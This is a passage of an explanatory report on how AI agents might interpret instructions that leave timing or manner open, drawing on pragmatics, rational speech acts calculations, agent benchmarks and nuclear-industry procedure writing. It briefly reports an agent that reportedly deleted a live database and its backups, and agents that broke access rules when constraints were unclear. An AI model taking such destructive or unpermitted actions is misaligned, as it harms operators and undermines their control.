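# How AI Agents Should Handle Instructions That Leave Timing or Manner Open

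## What an instruction leaves open when it does not say when or how

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with software tools attached, that carries out tasks by taking actions, often over many steps. People direct agents in ordinary language, and ordinary instructions rarely state every detail of timing and method. Suppose that an agent runs a company's servers and the engineer in charge writes "shut it down". The two have just been discussing one particular server, so "it" is clear enough. The agent could still do any of the following:

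- stop the program that the server runs and leave the machine on;
- refuse new requests, let those in progress finish, and then stop the machine;
- stop the machine at once and keep its disk;
- save the contents of its memory first, so that work can resume where it broke off;
- delete the machine for good.

The differences are large on a rented cloud server. According to Amazon's manual page *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, stopping a server erases its memory but keeps its main disk. Hibernating it first saves the memory to that disk. Terminating it permanently deletes the server and, by default, its main disk. Any of these could happen now, after tonight's backup or at the weekend.

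To carry out "shut it down", the agent has to act on a reading, which is one specific meaning of the instruction, precise enough to act on. Even if the agent never considers which reading to use, its tools fill in whatever it leaves out, and the result depends on the system. According to Arch Linux's manual page *shutdown(8)*, the Linux command "shutdown" with nothing after it powers the machine off after one minute. On older Linux systems, the same command defaulted to "single-user mode", a maintenance state in which the machine stays on. On many of Amazon's servers, a setting determines whether the command stops the machine, which is the default, or deletes it.

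In this report, an agent's operator is the person or organisation with authority to instruct it. Some AI companies use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for the companies and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products, and "users" for the people who then converse with the model. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* refers to developers and users instead. Any of these people can be an operator in the broad sense used here, provided they have authority to give the instruction.

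### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Philosophers of language distinguish several ways in which the meaning of an expression can be unclear. An expression is ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has separate meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses "bat" as a stock example. An instruction about time can be ambiguous in the same way. When told to "move the maintenance forward two hours", some people will start two hours earlier and others two hours later. The operator meant only one of these, so a compromise between them would be wrong either way.

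A vague word has one meaning but also has borderline cases, which *TRAVELER* (2025), a test of reasoning about time, describes as cases where ordinary speakers cannot say definitely whether the word applies. In "Restart it soon", for example, ten minutes from now is soon and next month is not, but four hours from now could be either. The length of time a word covers also depends on the event. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) gives examples in which "just" covers anything from a few minutes to several days. An older study, *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (1985), contrasts a man who has just smoked a cigarette with a man who has just married, and reports two experiments in which people put numbers on such intervals. An agent with a fixed rule that "soon" means ten minutes would therefore be wrong for many tasks. An institution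 can still set a number for one purpose. At Johns Hopkins Aramco Healthcare, the hospital in *A Quality Improvement Intervention Reduces the Time to Administration of Stat Medications*, staff had 30 minutes under hospital policy to deliver a drug that a doctor had ordered "stat".

An underspecified instruction omits a detail. If a speaker with three sisters says they will visit "one of my sisters", the statement is clear but doesn't specify which sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an example about manner, in which a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. The customer will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at a butcher's shop. Similarly, every word in "Back up the database" is clear, but the instruction doesn't say when to do it.

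According to the encyclopedia, it is often hard to tell several meanings from one general meaning, and "shut down" is a fair example. Researchers who study agents also do not all define ambiguity and underspecification the same way. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, calls a request semantically ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks information without which nobody could do the task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language itself, and calls a request underspecified if its words and context together do not determine a single sequence of actions. This second definition of underspecification is more useful for an agent. Under it, "shut it down" may be fully specified at a firm with a single written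 shutdown procedure and badly underspecified at another firm.

The distinctions matter somewhat in practice. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 tasks in versions where a piece of information was either open to several interpretations or missing, and missing information lowered the success rate more. But the agent faces much the same problem in each case, because it could do several things and the instruction doesn't determine which. From here on, "ambiguity" therefore covers all three. Everyday English already uses the word this loosely, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) likewise uses it to cover both ambiguity and vagueness.

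### Gaps of timing and gaps of manner

An instruction has temporal ambiguity if it doesn't say when to start, how fast to go, when to finish or how long it applies. It has manner ambiguity if it doesn't say what method to use, or to what degree or how abruptly to act. The table divides both kinds further.

| Gap | Example | What the agent still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | | |
| Start | "Restart the mail server." | Now, or after office hours? |
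| Pace | "Move our customers to the new system." | All in one night, or a few hundred a day? |
| Deadline | "Get the security patches installed." | By tonight, or by the end of the month? |
| Order | "Update the website and the database." | Which goes first? |
| Trigger | "Switch to the backup if the site gets slow." | How slow, and for how many minutes? |
| Duration | "Silence that alert." | For an hour, or until someone turns it back on? |
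| Expiry | "Approve any refund under £50." | Does this still hold next month? |
| **Manner** | | |
| Method | "Free up some disk space." | Delete old files, compress them or move them? |
| Degree | "Reduce our exposure to the dollar." | By a tenth, or to nothing? |
| Abruptness | "Take that server out of service." | Cut its connections, or let them finish? |
| Permitted side effects | "Make the nightly report run faster." | May other jobs run slower as a result? |

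Some of these are easy to confuse. Duration is how long an action's effect lasts, such as an alert staying silent for an hour. Expiry is when the instruction itself stops applying. An instruction with no expiry may keep producing new actions long after the operator has forgotten giving it. Pace is the speed of the work as a whole, while abruptness is how little warning each affected person or program gets. A migration can take six months and still cut every customer off without notice.

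Most short instructions have several gaps. "Shut it down" leaves open at least when to start, how long the shutdown should last, which method to use, how abruptly to act and which side effects are acceptable. If each of these five gaps can be filled in just two plausible ways, the instruction has 2⁵ = 32 readings, although many of the differences between them won't matter to anyone.

An instruction that states a time can still leave the timing open. According to Arch Linux, the time in a Linux shutdown command is only a lower bound, and the machine shuts down as soon as possible after it. If the stated time has already passed that day, the machine shuts down immediately, so an administrator who types "02:00" at three in the afternoon, meaning that night, shuts it down right then.

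Not every gap needs to be closed. *Position* (2026), which argues for keeping formal languages in use alongside natural language, separates two reasons for leaving out a detail. The speaker may have a preference and expect the listener to infer it from context, or may not mind, as with "use any reasonable color scheme". A wrong guess in the first case is a failure of communication, while any reasonable choice is acceptable in the second. The same instruction can fit either case. An operator who writes "clear out the temporary files" may not care when it happens, or may assume that any competent assistant knows to wait until the overnight jobs have finished using them.

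### Which object, and whether the agent may

Two other kinds of gap often accompany these and need different remedies. The first is not knowing which object the operator means. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of instructions to robots in furnished rooms, separates "referential ambiguity" from "execution ambiguity". An instruction has referential ambiguity if, for example, it mentions "the cup" and the room holds several. It has execution ambiguity, which is roughly a gap of manner, if the object is clear but the action is not. "Deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. Of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions in the dataset, 2,302 have execution ambiguity and the other 80% or so concern the object. The researchers generated many of the instructions to fit chosen types, so the proportion doesn't show how people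 talk, though it does suggest where research has concentrated.

Acting on the wrong object can be ruinous even when the timing is right. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system) reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, an error that a more exact start time would not have prevented.

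The second is not knowing whether one has permission. An agent may know exactly which server to stop, when and how, but not whether it is authorised to use the administrator's password. Huang and colleagues call permitted actions, access rules and approval rules "constraints", and vary them separately from a task's goal and context. Their results support this separation, because agents often failed to finish when the goal was unclear, but mostly finished and broke the rules on the way when the constraints were unclear.

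Whether a side effect is acceptable can be a question of permission as well as manner. An operator who is entitled to order a shutdown may not have said whether customers can lose unsaved work. If the operator has the authority to accept that loss, the agent only needs to know what the operator wants, which is a question of manner. If the operator lacks that authority, it is also a question of permission.

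The separation matters for evidence too, because most tests of agents vary the object or the permission but not the timing. The benchmark that Ji and colleagues built from software operations varies how clearly an instruction states the intended action, how precisely it identifies the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Its 69 families of tasks include silencing a known alert, pausing the automatic scaling of a queue and temporarily raising a processor quota. In practice, someone would have to decide how long each of these changes should last, but the benchmark does not vary duration. It covers manner somewhat better, since an agent that acts on the right target with a broader or more destructive command than necessary counts as having overstepped. Such tests therefore support only cautious inferences about timing.

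### Choosing a reading, asking, or acting with a flag

An agent that faces an ambiguous instruction can choose a reading and act on it without comment. If nothing in the situation points to another reading, it uses its default, such as the one-minute delay in the shutdown command. It can instead ask a clarifying question whose answer decides between the readings before acting. Or it can send a flag, a message that identifies the reading it chose, while it acts.

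Choosing silently is quickest and often right. But when the choice is wrong, the operator may learn of it only from its effects. *Managing Uncertainty in Time Expressions for Virtual Assistants* (Rong, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who asks for a work reminder "this afternoon" and gets it at noon, while out at lunch. That is a small nuisance, but silently choosing to delete a server rather than stop it could destroy a company's data.

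Asking uses up people's attention, even though it looks like the safe alternative. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave "approval fatigue" as a reason for showing fewer. The figure applies only by analogy, because a permission prompt is not quite a clarifying question, but people who keep getting questions with obvious answers will probably stop reading them carefully. There may also be nobody to answer. Anthropic says that operators, in its narrower sense of the word, are often not watching a conversation as it happens, and that some automated pipelines have no human user. Whether a question reaches anyone then depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and passes its questions to people.

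Asking about timing has a further drawback, because waiting for the reply postpones the start. If the agent asks "now or tonight?" and the operator meant "now" but answers an hour later, the agent has spent that hour acting on the wrong reading. Asking which cup the operator meant doesn't have this problem, because the agent doesn't choose a cup by waiting.

Flagging a plan instead of asking about it avoids the wait for a reply, but it protects the operator only if someone reads the message in time to correct the plan. If an agent writes at noon, "Stopping the server at 18:00 and keeping its disk", the operator has the afternoon to object. An operator who gets a similar message about a deletion already under way can do little more than note the loss.

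No single response suits every instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but it also considers it a fault to ask more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks. Claude has to judge which situation it is in, starting from what Anthropic calls "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want. Human listeners look for the same thing when someone gives them an order, mostly without noticing.

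## How listeners infer the timing and manner a speaker meant

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and what they assume about the speaker. If an engineer says "shut it down" to a colleague while they watch a server fail, the colleague will probably start at once. Nobody would act immediately if the engineer said the same words in a meeting about which machines to retire next month.

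### Why an imperative leaves the time open

The verb in a statement usually has a tense, so "I stopped the server" places the event in the past. The imperative "stop the server" has no tense. It refers to the future only because nobody can obey an order in the past, and the grammar allows any later time. An operator can therefore add "tonight" or "once the last customer has logged off" without contradiction. If the imperative itself meant "now", "stop the server tonight" would sound as odd as "stop the server now, tonight".

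A listener who starts at once on an instruction that gives no time has inferred "now" from the situation, and the speaker can withdraw it by adding "but there's no hurry". Linguists call this cancellability. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard way to tell inferences from literal meaning. A speaker can't withdraw literal meaning so easily, which is why "shut it down, but leave it running" makes no sense. Manner works the same way. In most offices "shut it down" suggests an orderly shutdown, but an operator can add "just pull the plug" without contradicting anything. An agent should therefore hold an inferred start time or method less firmly than a stated one, and expect that a later message may overturn it.

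### Grice's maxims and Levinson's heuristics

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by supposing that people in a conversation cooperate. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) quotes his cooperative principle, under which each person should make a contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs". Grice added four maxims, which apply to orders with a little adjustment.

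The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the listener needs and no more. An operator who wanted a server off at exactly 18:00 would have said so, since no agent could guess it. Leaving out the time suggests the operator thinks the right time is obvious or doesn't mind when it happens. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. If "shut it down" arrives two minutes after an intrusion alarm, the operator is probably reacting to the alarm and wants the server off immediately. The maxim of manner is to be brief, clear and orderly, so "update the website and the database" weakly suggests updating the website first.

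Under the maxim of quality, speakers say only what they believe to be true. This maxim fits orders least well, because an order is neither true nor false. The nearest equivalent for an order is that the operator wants the thing done and believes it is possible. If an operator asks for a gentle shutdown of a server that crashed an hour ago, the operator is wrong to believe it is possible, and the agent should report the crash instead of looking for a clever way to interpret the instruction.

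Listeners also draw conclusions when a speaker openly departs from a maxim. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I let the current jobs finish first?" and the operator answers, "Shut it down." The answer gives less information than the agent asked for, and a human colleague would probably take it as an impatient no. But that inference is unsafe, because an operator who hadn't read the question might have sent the same words.

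The linguist Stephen Levinson later proposed simpler heuristics, including that what a speaker leaves unsaid is the usual case and that unusual wording signals an unusual case. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) illustrates both with a pair of sentences. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary, direct killing, whereas "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a more roundabout one. Likewise, "stop the server" suggests the ordinary stop command, while "get the server into a state where it isn't running" suggests that the ordinary command won't work, perhaps because someone has already tried it.

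Language models have had trouble with unusual wording. Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote 15 short stories, each with a plain and a roundabout version of the same remark, and asked a model whether the speaker meant a typical or an atypical situation. With a simple prompt, the model chose the typical situation almost every time, whichever wording it read. The researchers then split the task into steps. A model proposed how speakers would normally describe each situation and judged whether any of these descriptions was simpler than the actual remark. The program ruled out any situation that the speaker could have described more simply, then picked the more likely of those that remained.

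This version was right about 80% of the time for both kinds of wording. Accuracy rose sharply for the roundabout remarks but fell for the plain ones, so telling a model to look for special meanings sometimes makes it misinterpret plain remarks. The paper's other tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and current agents may well do better.

### Common ground

Levinson's heuristics depend on what is usual, which varies from place to place. People may stop a test machine without warning, but they let customers finish paying before they stop a shop's payment system. An operator can safely leave out how to stop a system only if the agent knows the local habit and the operator knows that it does. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "common ground" for information that both sides have and know they share.

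Common ground grows with repetition. Cao and Schuster, in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, cite a 1986 study by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs in which partners who repeatedly referred to the same object settled on shorter descriptions of it. An operator who has spent a month telling an agent to "stop taking orders, wait for the queue to empty, then shut down" may write only "shut it down" and mean the whole routine. If the agent starts each session with no record of earlier ones, it lacks the common ground the operator is relying on.

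### The rational speech acts model

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman developed the rational speech acts model, which expresses this kind of reasoning as probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes its three layers. A literal listener considers only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener, the agent's role here, uses the speaker's choice of words to infer what the speaker probably wanted.

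Let r be a reading and u a phrase. P(r) is the prior, meaning the probability of the reading before the agent hears the phrase. T(u, r) is 1 if the phrase fits the reading and 0 if it doesn't. C(u) is the cost of using the phrase, such as its length, and α, the "rationality" of the speaker, is how reliably the speaker picks the most useful phrase. Then:

Literal listener: L₀(r | u) ∝ T(u, r) × P(r)

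Speaker: S₁(u | r) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(r | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(r | u) ∝ S₁(u | r) × P(r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the total for all the readings, or for all the phrases in the speaker's case, gives probabilities. The last line is Bayes' rule, as *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains. The listener combines how likely each reading was beforehand with how likely a speaker who meant it would have been to choose those words.

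Suppose an operator says "shut it down", which could mean "stop abruptly now" (prior 0.3) or "finish current work, then stop" (prior 0.7). The operator could also have said "stop it now and drop its current work", which fits only the abrupt reading, or "stop it once its current work is done", which fits only the gradual one. In this example, α is 1 and all costs are 0.

1. "Shut it down" fits both readings, so the literal listener learns nothing from it and stays at 0.3 and 0.7. Each explicit phrase raises its own reading to 1.
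2. With α at 1 and no costs, the speaker formula reduces to S₁(u | r) ∝ L₀(r | u). An operator who wants an abrupt stop therefore says "shut it down" with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) ≈ 0.23. For an operator who wants a gradual stop, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.41.
3. The pragmatic listener multiplies by the priors, which gives 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.069 for the abrupt reading and 0.7 × 0.41 ≈ 0.288 for the gradual one. The probability of the abrupt reading is 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.288) ≈ 0.19.

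The probability of the abrupt reading has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.19 because an operator who wanted the less expected kind of shutdown had more reason to spell it out. This is a numerical version of the first of Levinson's heuristics. There is still almost one chance in five that the operator wanted an abrupt stop, and whether the agent can accept that risk depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

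The result of 0.19 depends on the assumptions. It falls to about 0.10 if α is 2, which represents a speaker who chooses more carefully. Accounting for phrase length weakens the inference. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) divides a phrase's usefulness by its length, and doing the same here gives about 0.23, because "shut it down" has three words and each of the explicit phrases has eight. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) adds rounds in which the speaker anticipates the pragmatic listener. One more round lowers the original 0.19 to about 0.13. Endless rounds would lower it to zero, so that "shut it down" would mean only the gradual stop, but few operators are likely to reason that far.

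A less obvious assumption is that the operator knows the agent's priors. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* uses a literal listener that by default treats all readings as equally likely. With that default, "Shut it down" would be equally useful to both kinds of operator, each would say it a third of the time, and the agent's estimate would stay at 0.30. The estimate falls to 0.19 only if the operator expects the agent to favour the gradual reading, so the priors have to be what Clark calls common ground.

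This inference also assumes that the operator has time to choose a phrase. An operator with no time for an explicit phrase says "shut it down" whichever reading they mean, so the probability in step 2 becomes 1 for both readings and the agent's estimate again stays at 0.30. If operators are this rushed half the time, regardless of which reading they mean, the estimate is about 0.27.

But an emergency often causes both haste and the wish for an abrupt stop. Suppose that operators who want an abrupt stop never have time to say so, while those who want a gradual stop choose their words as before. The probability that the same three words mean an abrupt stop is then 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.41) ≈ 0.51, which makes the abrupt reading slightly more likely than the gradual one.

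| What the agent assumes about the operator | Probability of the abrupt reading |
|---|---|
| Has time to choose words and knows the agent's priors | 0.19 |
| Is too rushed to be explicit half the time, whatever the reading | 0.27 |
| Is always too rushed to be explicit | 0.30 |
| Has time, but doesn't know which reading the agent favours | 0.30 |
| Is too rushed to be explicit only when an abrupt stop is needed | 0.51 |

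### How widely people differ over vague time words

In the example, everyone agrees on which readings a phrase fits, but people agree much less about vague words. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* uses 16,800 ratings from native English speakers, who judged, for example, whether "Tom had his birthday recently" suits a birthday one day ago. A hundred people rated each of six events. On a scale from 0 to 1, individual ratings lay on average 0.20 from the researchers' fitted curves, with averages ranging from 0.16 for "just" to 0.28 for "some time ago".

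That figure mixes disagreement between people with errors in the curves. But when the researchers gave each pairing of word and event its own curve, 24 in all, the average gap was still 0.20, so disagreement probably accounts for much of it. The differences between events were far larger. The time scale the researchers fitted for marriage was about 2,500 times the one for brushing teeth.

These ratings concern words about the past, and there is less evidence about "soon". *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* found that people gave longer estimates for vague time words when an act was rare or took a long time. If "soon" follows the same pattern, "move our customers soon" allows more time than "restart it soon". Rong and colleagues found that people also use imprecise time expressions to convey uncertainty or a task's priority, so an operator who says "do this one soon" may have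 no interval in mind and might only mean "do this one first".

A vague phrase for duration, such as "for a bit" in "silence that alert for a bit", can cover quite different lengths of time in different situations. Cao and Schuster showed people a man in an airport queue next to a sign giving the waiting time, and asked them to divide 100 points among things he might say. "I'll be here for a bit" received an average of 56 points when the wait was 15 minutes and 8 when it was 45. "For a while" rose from 6 points at five minutes to a peak of 46 at an hour. When the scene was instead a woman lying down with a timer running, "for a bit" stayed between 35 and 48 points from five minutes to an hour.

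In a second experiment, with 60 people, half repeatedly heard the man say "for a bit" about a 30-minute wait, and the other half heard "for a while". Each group then expected him to keep using the phrase it had heard. The average wait also differed between the groups, which might explain part of the effect, but the result suggests that listeners can learn one speaker's habits within a few minutes. An agent could do the same with a record of how long each operator has wanted alerts silenced.

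Colleagues in the same workplace can also disagree about what is urgent. Quan, Morra and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptions of urgency*, found that physicians and nurses disagreed mainly because they had different time frames and contexts in mind, not because they judged the patient's condition differently. Urgent words can also lose their effect. At the hospital with the 30-minute rule for "stat" drugs, staff met the rule for only 20% of orders when *A Quality Improvement Intervention Reduces the Time to Administration of Stat Medications* began, and the researchers warn that overuse makes the word less effective. Under the rational speech acts model, an agent learns nothing from "urgent" if the operator marks every task that way, because the word is then equally likely whatever the operator wants.

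### Speakers who misjudge how clear they are

The speaker in the model correctly predicts what the literal listener will understand, but real speakers are worse at this. The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly found that people who said ambiguous sentences aloud tended to overestimate how often their listeners understood what they meant. An operator who knows that the backup runs tonight may think "shut it down" obviously means "after the backup", and so not mention the backup.

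Working instructions often leave timing or manner open, as orders to give a drug "as needed" show. In *Lost in Translation*, Ripoche, Rodier and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 of these orders at a French hospital for older patients. A physician, a nurse and a pharmacist independently judged whether each order's wording was clear enough to act on safely, and all three approved only 51.3%. Their agreement was weak, with kappa scores between 0.28 and 0.36 depending on the type of ward (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

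French guidance says that such orders should state how long they remain valid, but none of the 1,035 had a stop date. The study shows that an instruction can look complete to one trained reader and incomplete to another. It had only seven raters, and they judged whether the wording was clear without having to say what it meant, so it doesn't show how often anyone would have given a drug at the wrong time.

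### How people and models treat an unreliable speaker

Bila and colleagues tested whether a listener can stop drawing inferences from what a speaker leaves out while still trusting what the speaker says. In their game, a builder receives instructions for stacking coloured blocks. After an instruction to stack three blue blocks, the next might be to stack two more to the left, without naming a colour. The builder would naturally infer that these should be blue too. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out the colour or number only when such an inference is correct. Literal Lisa leaves them out just as often, in 12 of 20 instructions, but the inference is wrong in eight of those 12. Both speakers' complete instructions are always reliable, and after each turn the builder sees what the speaker wanted.

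The researchers tested three models from 2025, all since superseded: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one version of the test, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. People showed a larger difference than any of the models. Lisa's complete instructions didn't lower the models' confidence, so the drop was correctly limited to instructions where she left something out.

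In another version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the builder could ask one question per turn, which deducted 5 points. When Lisa's instruction is incomplete, a builder that asks and then builds correctly gains 5 points, while one that relies on the usual inference loses 3.3 on average. With Pia, the inference earns 10 points, and asking first reduces that to 5. A builder that had learned the difference would question Lisa much more than Pia, but none of the models did. Over 20 turns, Gemini asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had fallen most with Lisa, asked almost no questions of either. It built 73.1% of the structures correctly, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. A builder that always made the usual inference and never asked would have built 80% correctly.

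Human builders did ask more often with Lisa than with Pia. Among the 40 people who asked at least one question, questions came on 37.1% of turns with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison with the models is imperfect because the people played an earlier version in which questions did not lower the score and nobody answered them. The missing details were also colours and numbers, so the results apply to timing only by analogy. If an operator, like Lisa, kept leaving out details such as "after the backup", an agent that behaved like these models might rate its own reading as doubtful and still not ask.

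### Operators under stress and strangers

Many operators, however, don't choose their words as the theory assumes. Someone whose systems are failing types the first phrase that comes to mind, and a stranger doesn't know what the agent considers normal. In either case, the agent would be finding meaning in a choice the operator never made. Keysar and Henly's findings extend the problem to operators who are calm and know the agent well, who may also leave out something essential because it seems obvious to them.

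The objection is right about an agent that treats every operator like Pia. But the pragmatic listener can use any description of how a speaker chooses words, even one of a speaker who chooses badly. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), for instance, pairs literal and pragmatic listeners with speakers who reason to different depths. If an agent assumes that a stranger doesn't know its priors, the abrupt reading of "shut it down" stays at 0.30. The agent then learns nothing from the missing words, but it can still use the literal meaning and the situation, such as an alarm, the time of day or the jobs still running. The experiments with Lisa and with "for a bit" both suggest that people make this kind of adjustment.

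To do this, the agent has to know what kind of operator it is dealing with. The builders in the block game saw the right answer after each of 20 turns, but an agent that shuts down a server for a stranger may get no feedback until somebody complains. The agent can also misjudge the operator's state. If it assumes the operator is calm during an emergency, it will put the abrupt reading at 0.19 when 0.51 would be closer. With a new operator, it is therefore safer to assume that missing words reveal little, and to rely on the situation or ask.

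Defining the meaning in advance removes much of the guesswork. At the French hospital, insulin was the only drug that doctors ordered "as needed" under a written protocol, and the raters agreed on all of those orders.

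## How written procedures pin down timing and manner

Organisations that handle dangerous equipment have long tried to write instructions that leave the reader nothing to guess. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (DOE-STD-1029-92, 1992) explains how to do this at the department's facilities, some of which have nuclear reactors. According to the guide, users "should not have to infer the meaning" of an instruction. The department expects the writer to state what Grice's listener would have to work out.

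The guide is now archived. The department cancelled it in July 2015, according to *HPI Task 19-1 Table of Contents*, a list of policy documents from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors. The department replaced it with two documents from an industry group, the Procedure Professionals Association: *Procedure Process Description* and *Procedure Writers' Manual*. The old guide still has some influence. Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte (2021) took much of their *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide* from it word for word. They wrote theirs for Sandia National Laboratories, where some staff work on nuclear weapons.

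### Order, conditions and clocks

Under the 1992 guide, every step is a command that starts with a verb and names its object exactly, such as "Open door DW-9". Users carry out the steps in the written order unless the procedure directs otherwise. If the order doesn't matter, the writer adds a note that users may do the steps in any order, and if two methods are equally good, the step begins "Perform one of the following actions". This wording shows users that the writer has no preference, which is often unclear when a short instruction leaves out a detail.

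Conditions come before actions, as in "IF the plug piece is not clean, THEN wipe the cone base". A person who reads the action first may start it before reaching the condition. The order matters less for agents, which usually receive the whole message before they act, but they could benefit from the guide's advice against mixing AND with OR. For example, "Restart the server if it is slow or it has crashed and nobody is using it" leaves it unclear whether an agent may restart a slow server while people are using it.

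The guide's example of steps with a time limit gives the user 20 minutes to finish a sequence. A note first warns that the next step starts the clock. The user then writes down the starting time and the time 20 minutes later, by which the last step must be complete. Anyone who finishes late has to repeat the sequence. An operator who tells an agent "you have 20 minutes" leaves open when the clock starts and what to do if time runs out, both of which the guide's example specifies.

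Some steps apply for a long time, such as watching a gauge and acting if it passes a certain level. The writer has to state which part of the procedure such a step covers and tell the user when to stop. People often leave out the stopping point when they give everyday instructions to agents.

### Verbs and adverbs

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Action Verb List* (1992), an appendix to the guide, describes "increase" without qualification as "almost meaningless". Its better version is "increase flow to maintain level above the inlet standpipe", which makes clear how far to go by giving the result to achieve. The department also advises each site to keep its own list of verbs, define them precisely and use them consistently.

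Consistent wording matters because readers look for a reason when the wording changes. If a procedure uses "stop the pump" in one step and "halt the fan" in the next, a careful reader may wonder whether halting is more abrupt. That reader is applying Levinson's heuristic about unusual wording, when the writer only wanted variety.

The list doesn't quite give each verb a single meaning. To "close" a device means to let electricity flow or to prevent fluid from flowing, depending on the device. Few of the definitions include pace or manner. "Bleed" is an exception, because it means removing fluid "at a restricted flow rate". "Shut down" means only "Remove from operational status", and "reduce" means to decrease a variable "to meet a procedure requirement". For both, the rest of the step has to supply the timing and the amount.

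Adverbs are a poor way to specify timing or manner. The U.S. Department of Energy prefers "Drain the tank at 10 gallons/minute" to "Drain the tank slowly". Greenwald-Yarnell and colleagues list words to avoid, including "gradually", "quickly", "frequently" and "as needed", the phrase that caused disagreement at the French hospital. They also change "If necessary, replace dust covers" to an instruction to replace the covers if nobody has already done so. The user can check this by looking, without judging what is necessary.

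### Which verbs technicians found ambiguous

*A Study of Potential Sources of Linguistic Ambiguity in Written Work Instructions* (Matzen, 2009) tested whether recommended verbs had one meaning for the people who used them. The survey covered 110 words from the department's guide and a manual for the Pantex nuclear weapons plant. Six Sandia nuclear weapons technicians wrote a sentence for each word, using the first context that came to mind.

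Matzen judged 32 of the words unambiguous. Another 44 had several uses but were unlikely to confuse anyone, because the meanings were close or were distinguishable by grammar. The remaining 34 were riskier, and 25 had more than one technical meaning. "Follow", for example, could mean doing one thing after another or obeying a procedure. "Monitor" could mean checking something periodically or watching for anything unusual, so an agent told to monitor a queue might check it once an hour or all the time.

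The survey looked for words with several meanings, but most gaps of timing and manner are missing details. "Reduce" counted as unambiguous because all the technicians used it in one sense, yet an agent that knows it means "make smaller" still doesn't know by how much or how fast. One technician's sentence for "release" was "Release gas slowly". Matzen was concerned with the several meanings of "release", but the reader would also need to know how slowly to release the gas.

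With only six respondents, the study can show that a word has several meanings but not that it has just one. Matzen calls the study preliminary and recommends a larger survey. The study didn't include "shut down" or "increase".

### Simplified Technical English

The aerospace industry commonly restricts the vocabulary of written procedures. *Recommendations for Reducing Ambiguity in Written Procedures* (Matzen, 2009) describes Simplified English, now called Simplified Technical English, as a standardised set of English words with only one sense each. Allowing only one sense per word can prevent ambiguity about timing when one of the word's usual senses concerns time. A writer could use "follow" to mean "come after" or "obey", but not both. Likewise, "hold" couldn't mean both "wait" and "keep in position".

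Matzen cites studies from the 1990s in which Simplified English improved comprehension and reduced errors, particularly with complex texts. But Simplified English places a heavy burden on writers, and there was little research on which of its features help. Restricting vocabulary also doesn't add missing details, such as when to stop a pump.

Matzen proposed a less restrictive dictionary, which would define each word by the meaning most readers think of first. Writers could still use other meanings if the context made them clear. Matzen also suggested that reviewers restate new instructions in their own words, because a writer and a reader can each be sure that an instruction has only one meaning yet understand it differently. An operator could likewise ask an agent to restate a standing instruction in its own words before relying on it, much as pilots read back a controller's instructions.

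### How nuclear rules start a clock

US nuclear plants operate under technical specifications, a set of limits and required actions attached to each plant's licence. According to the *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the current standard format lists the actions in three columns: condition, required action and completion time.

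The NRC's *Completion Times*, part of the certificate for a system that stores spent nuclear fuel, explains the format with examples. One of them works like this, with labels standing in for the last two actions:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
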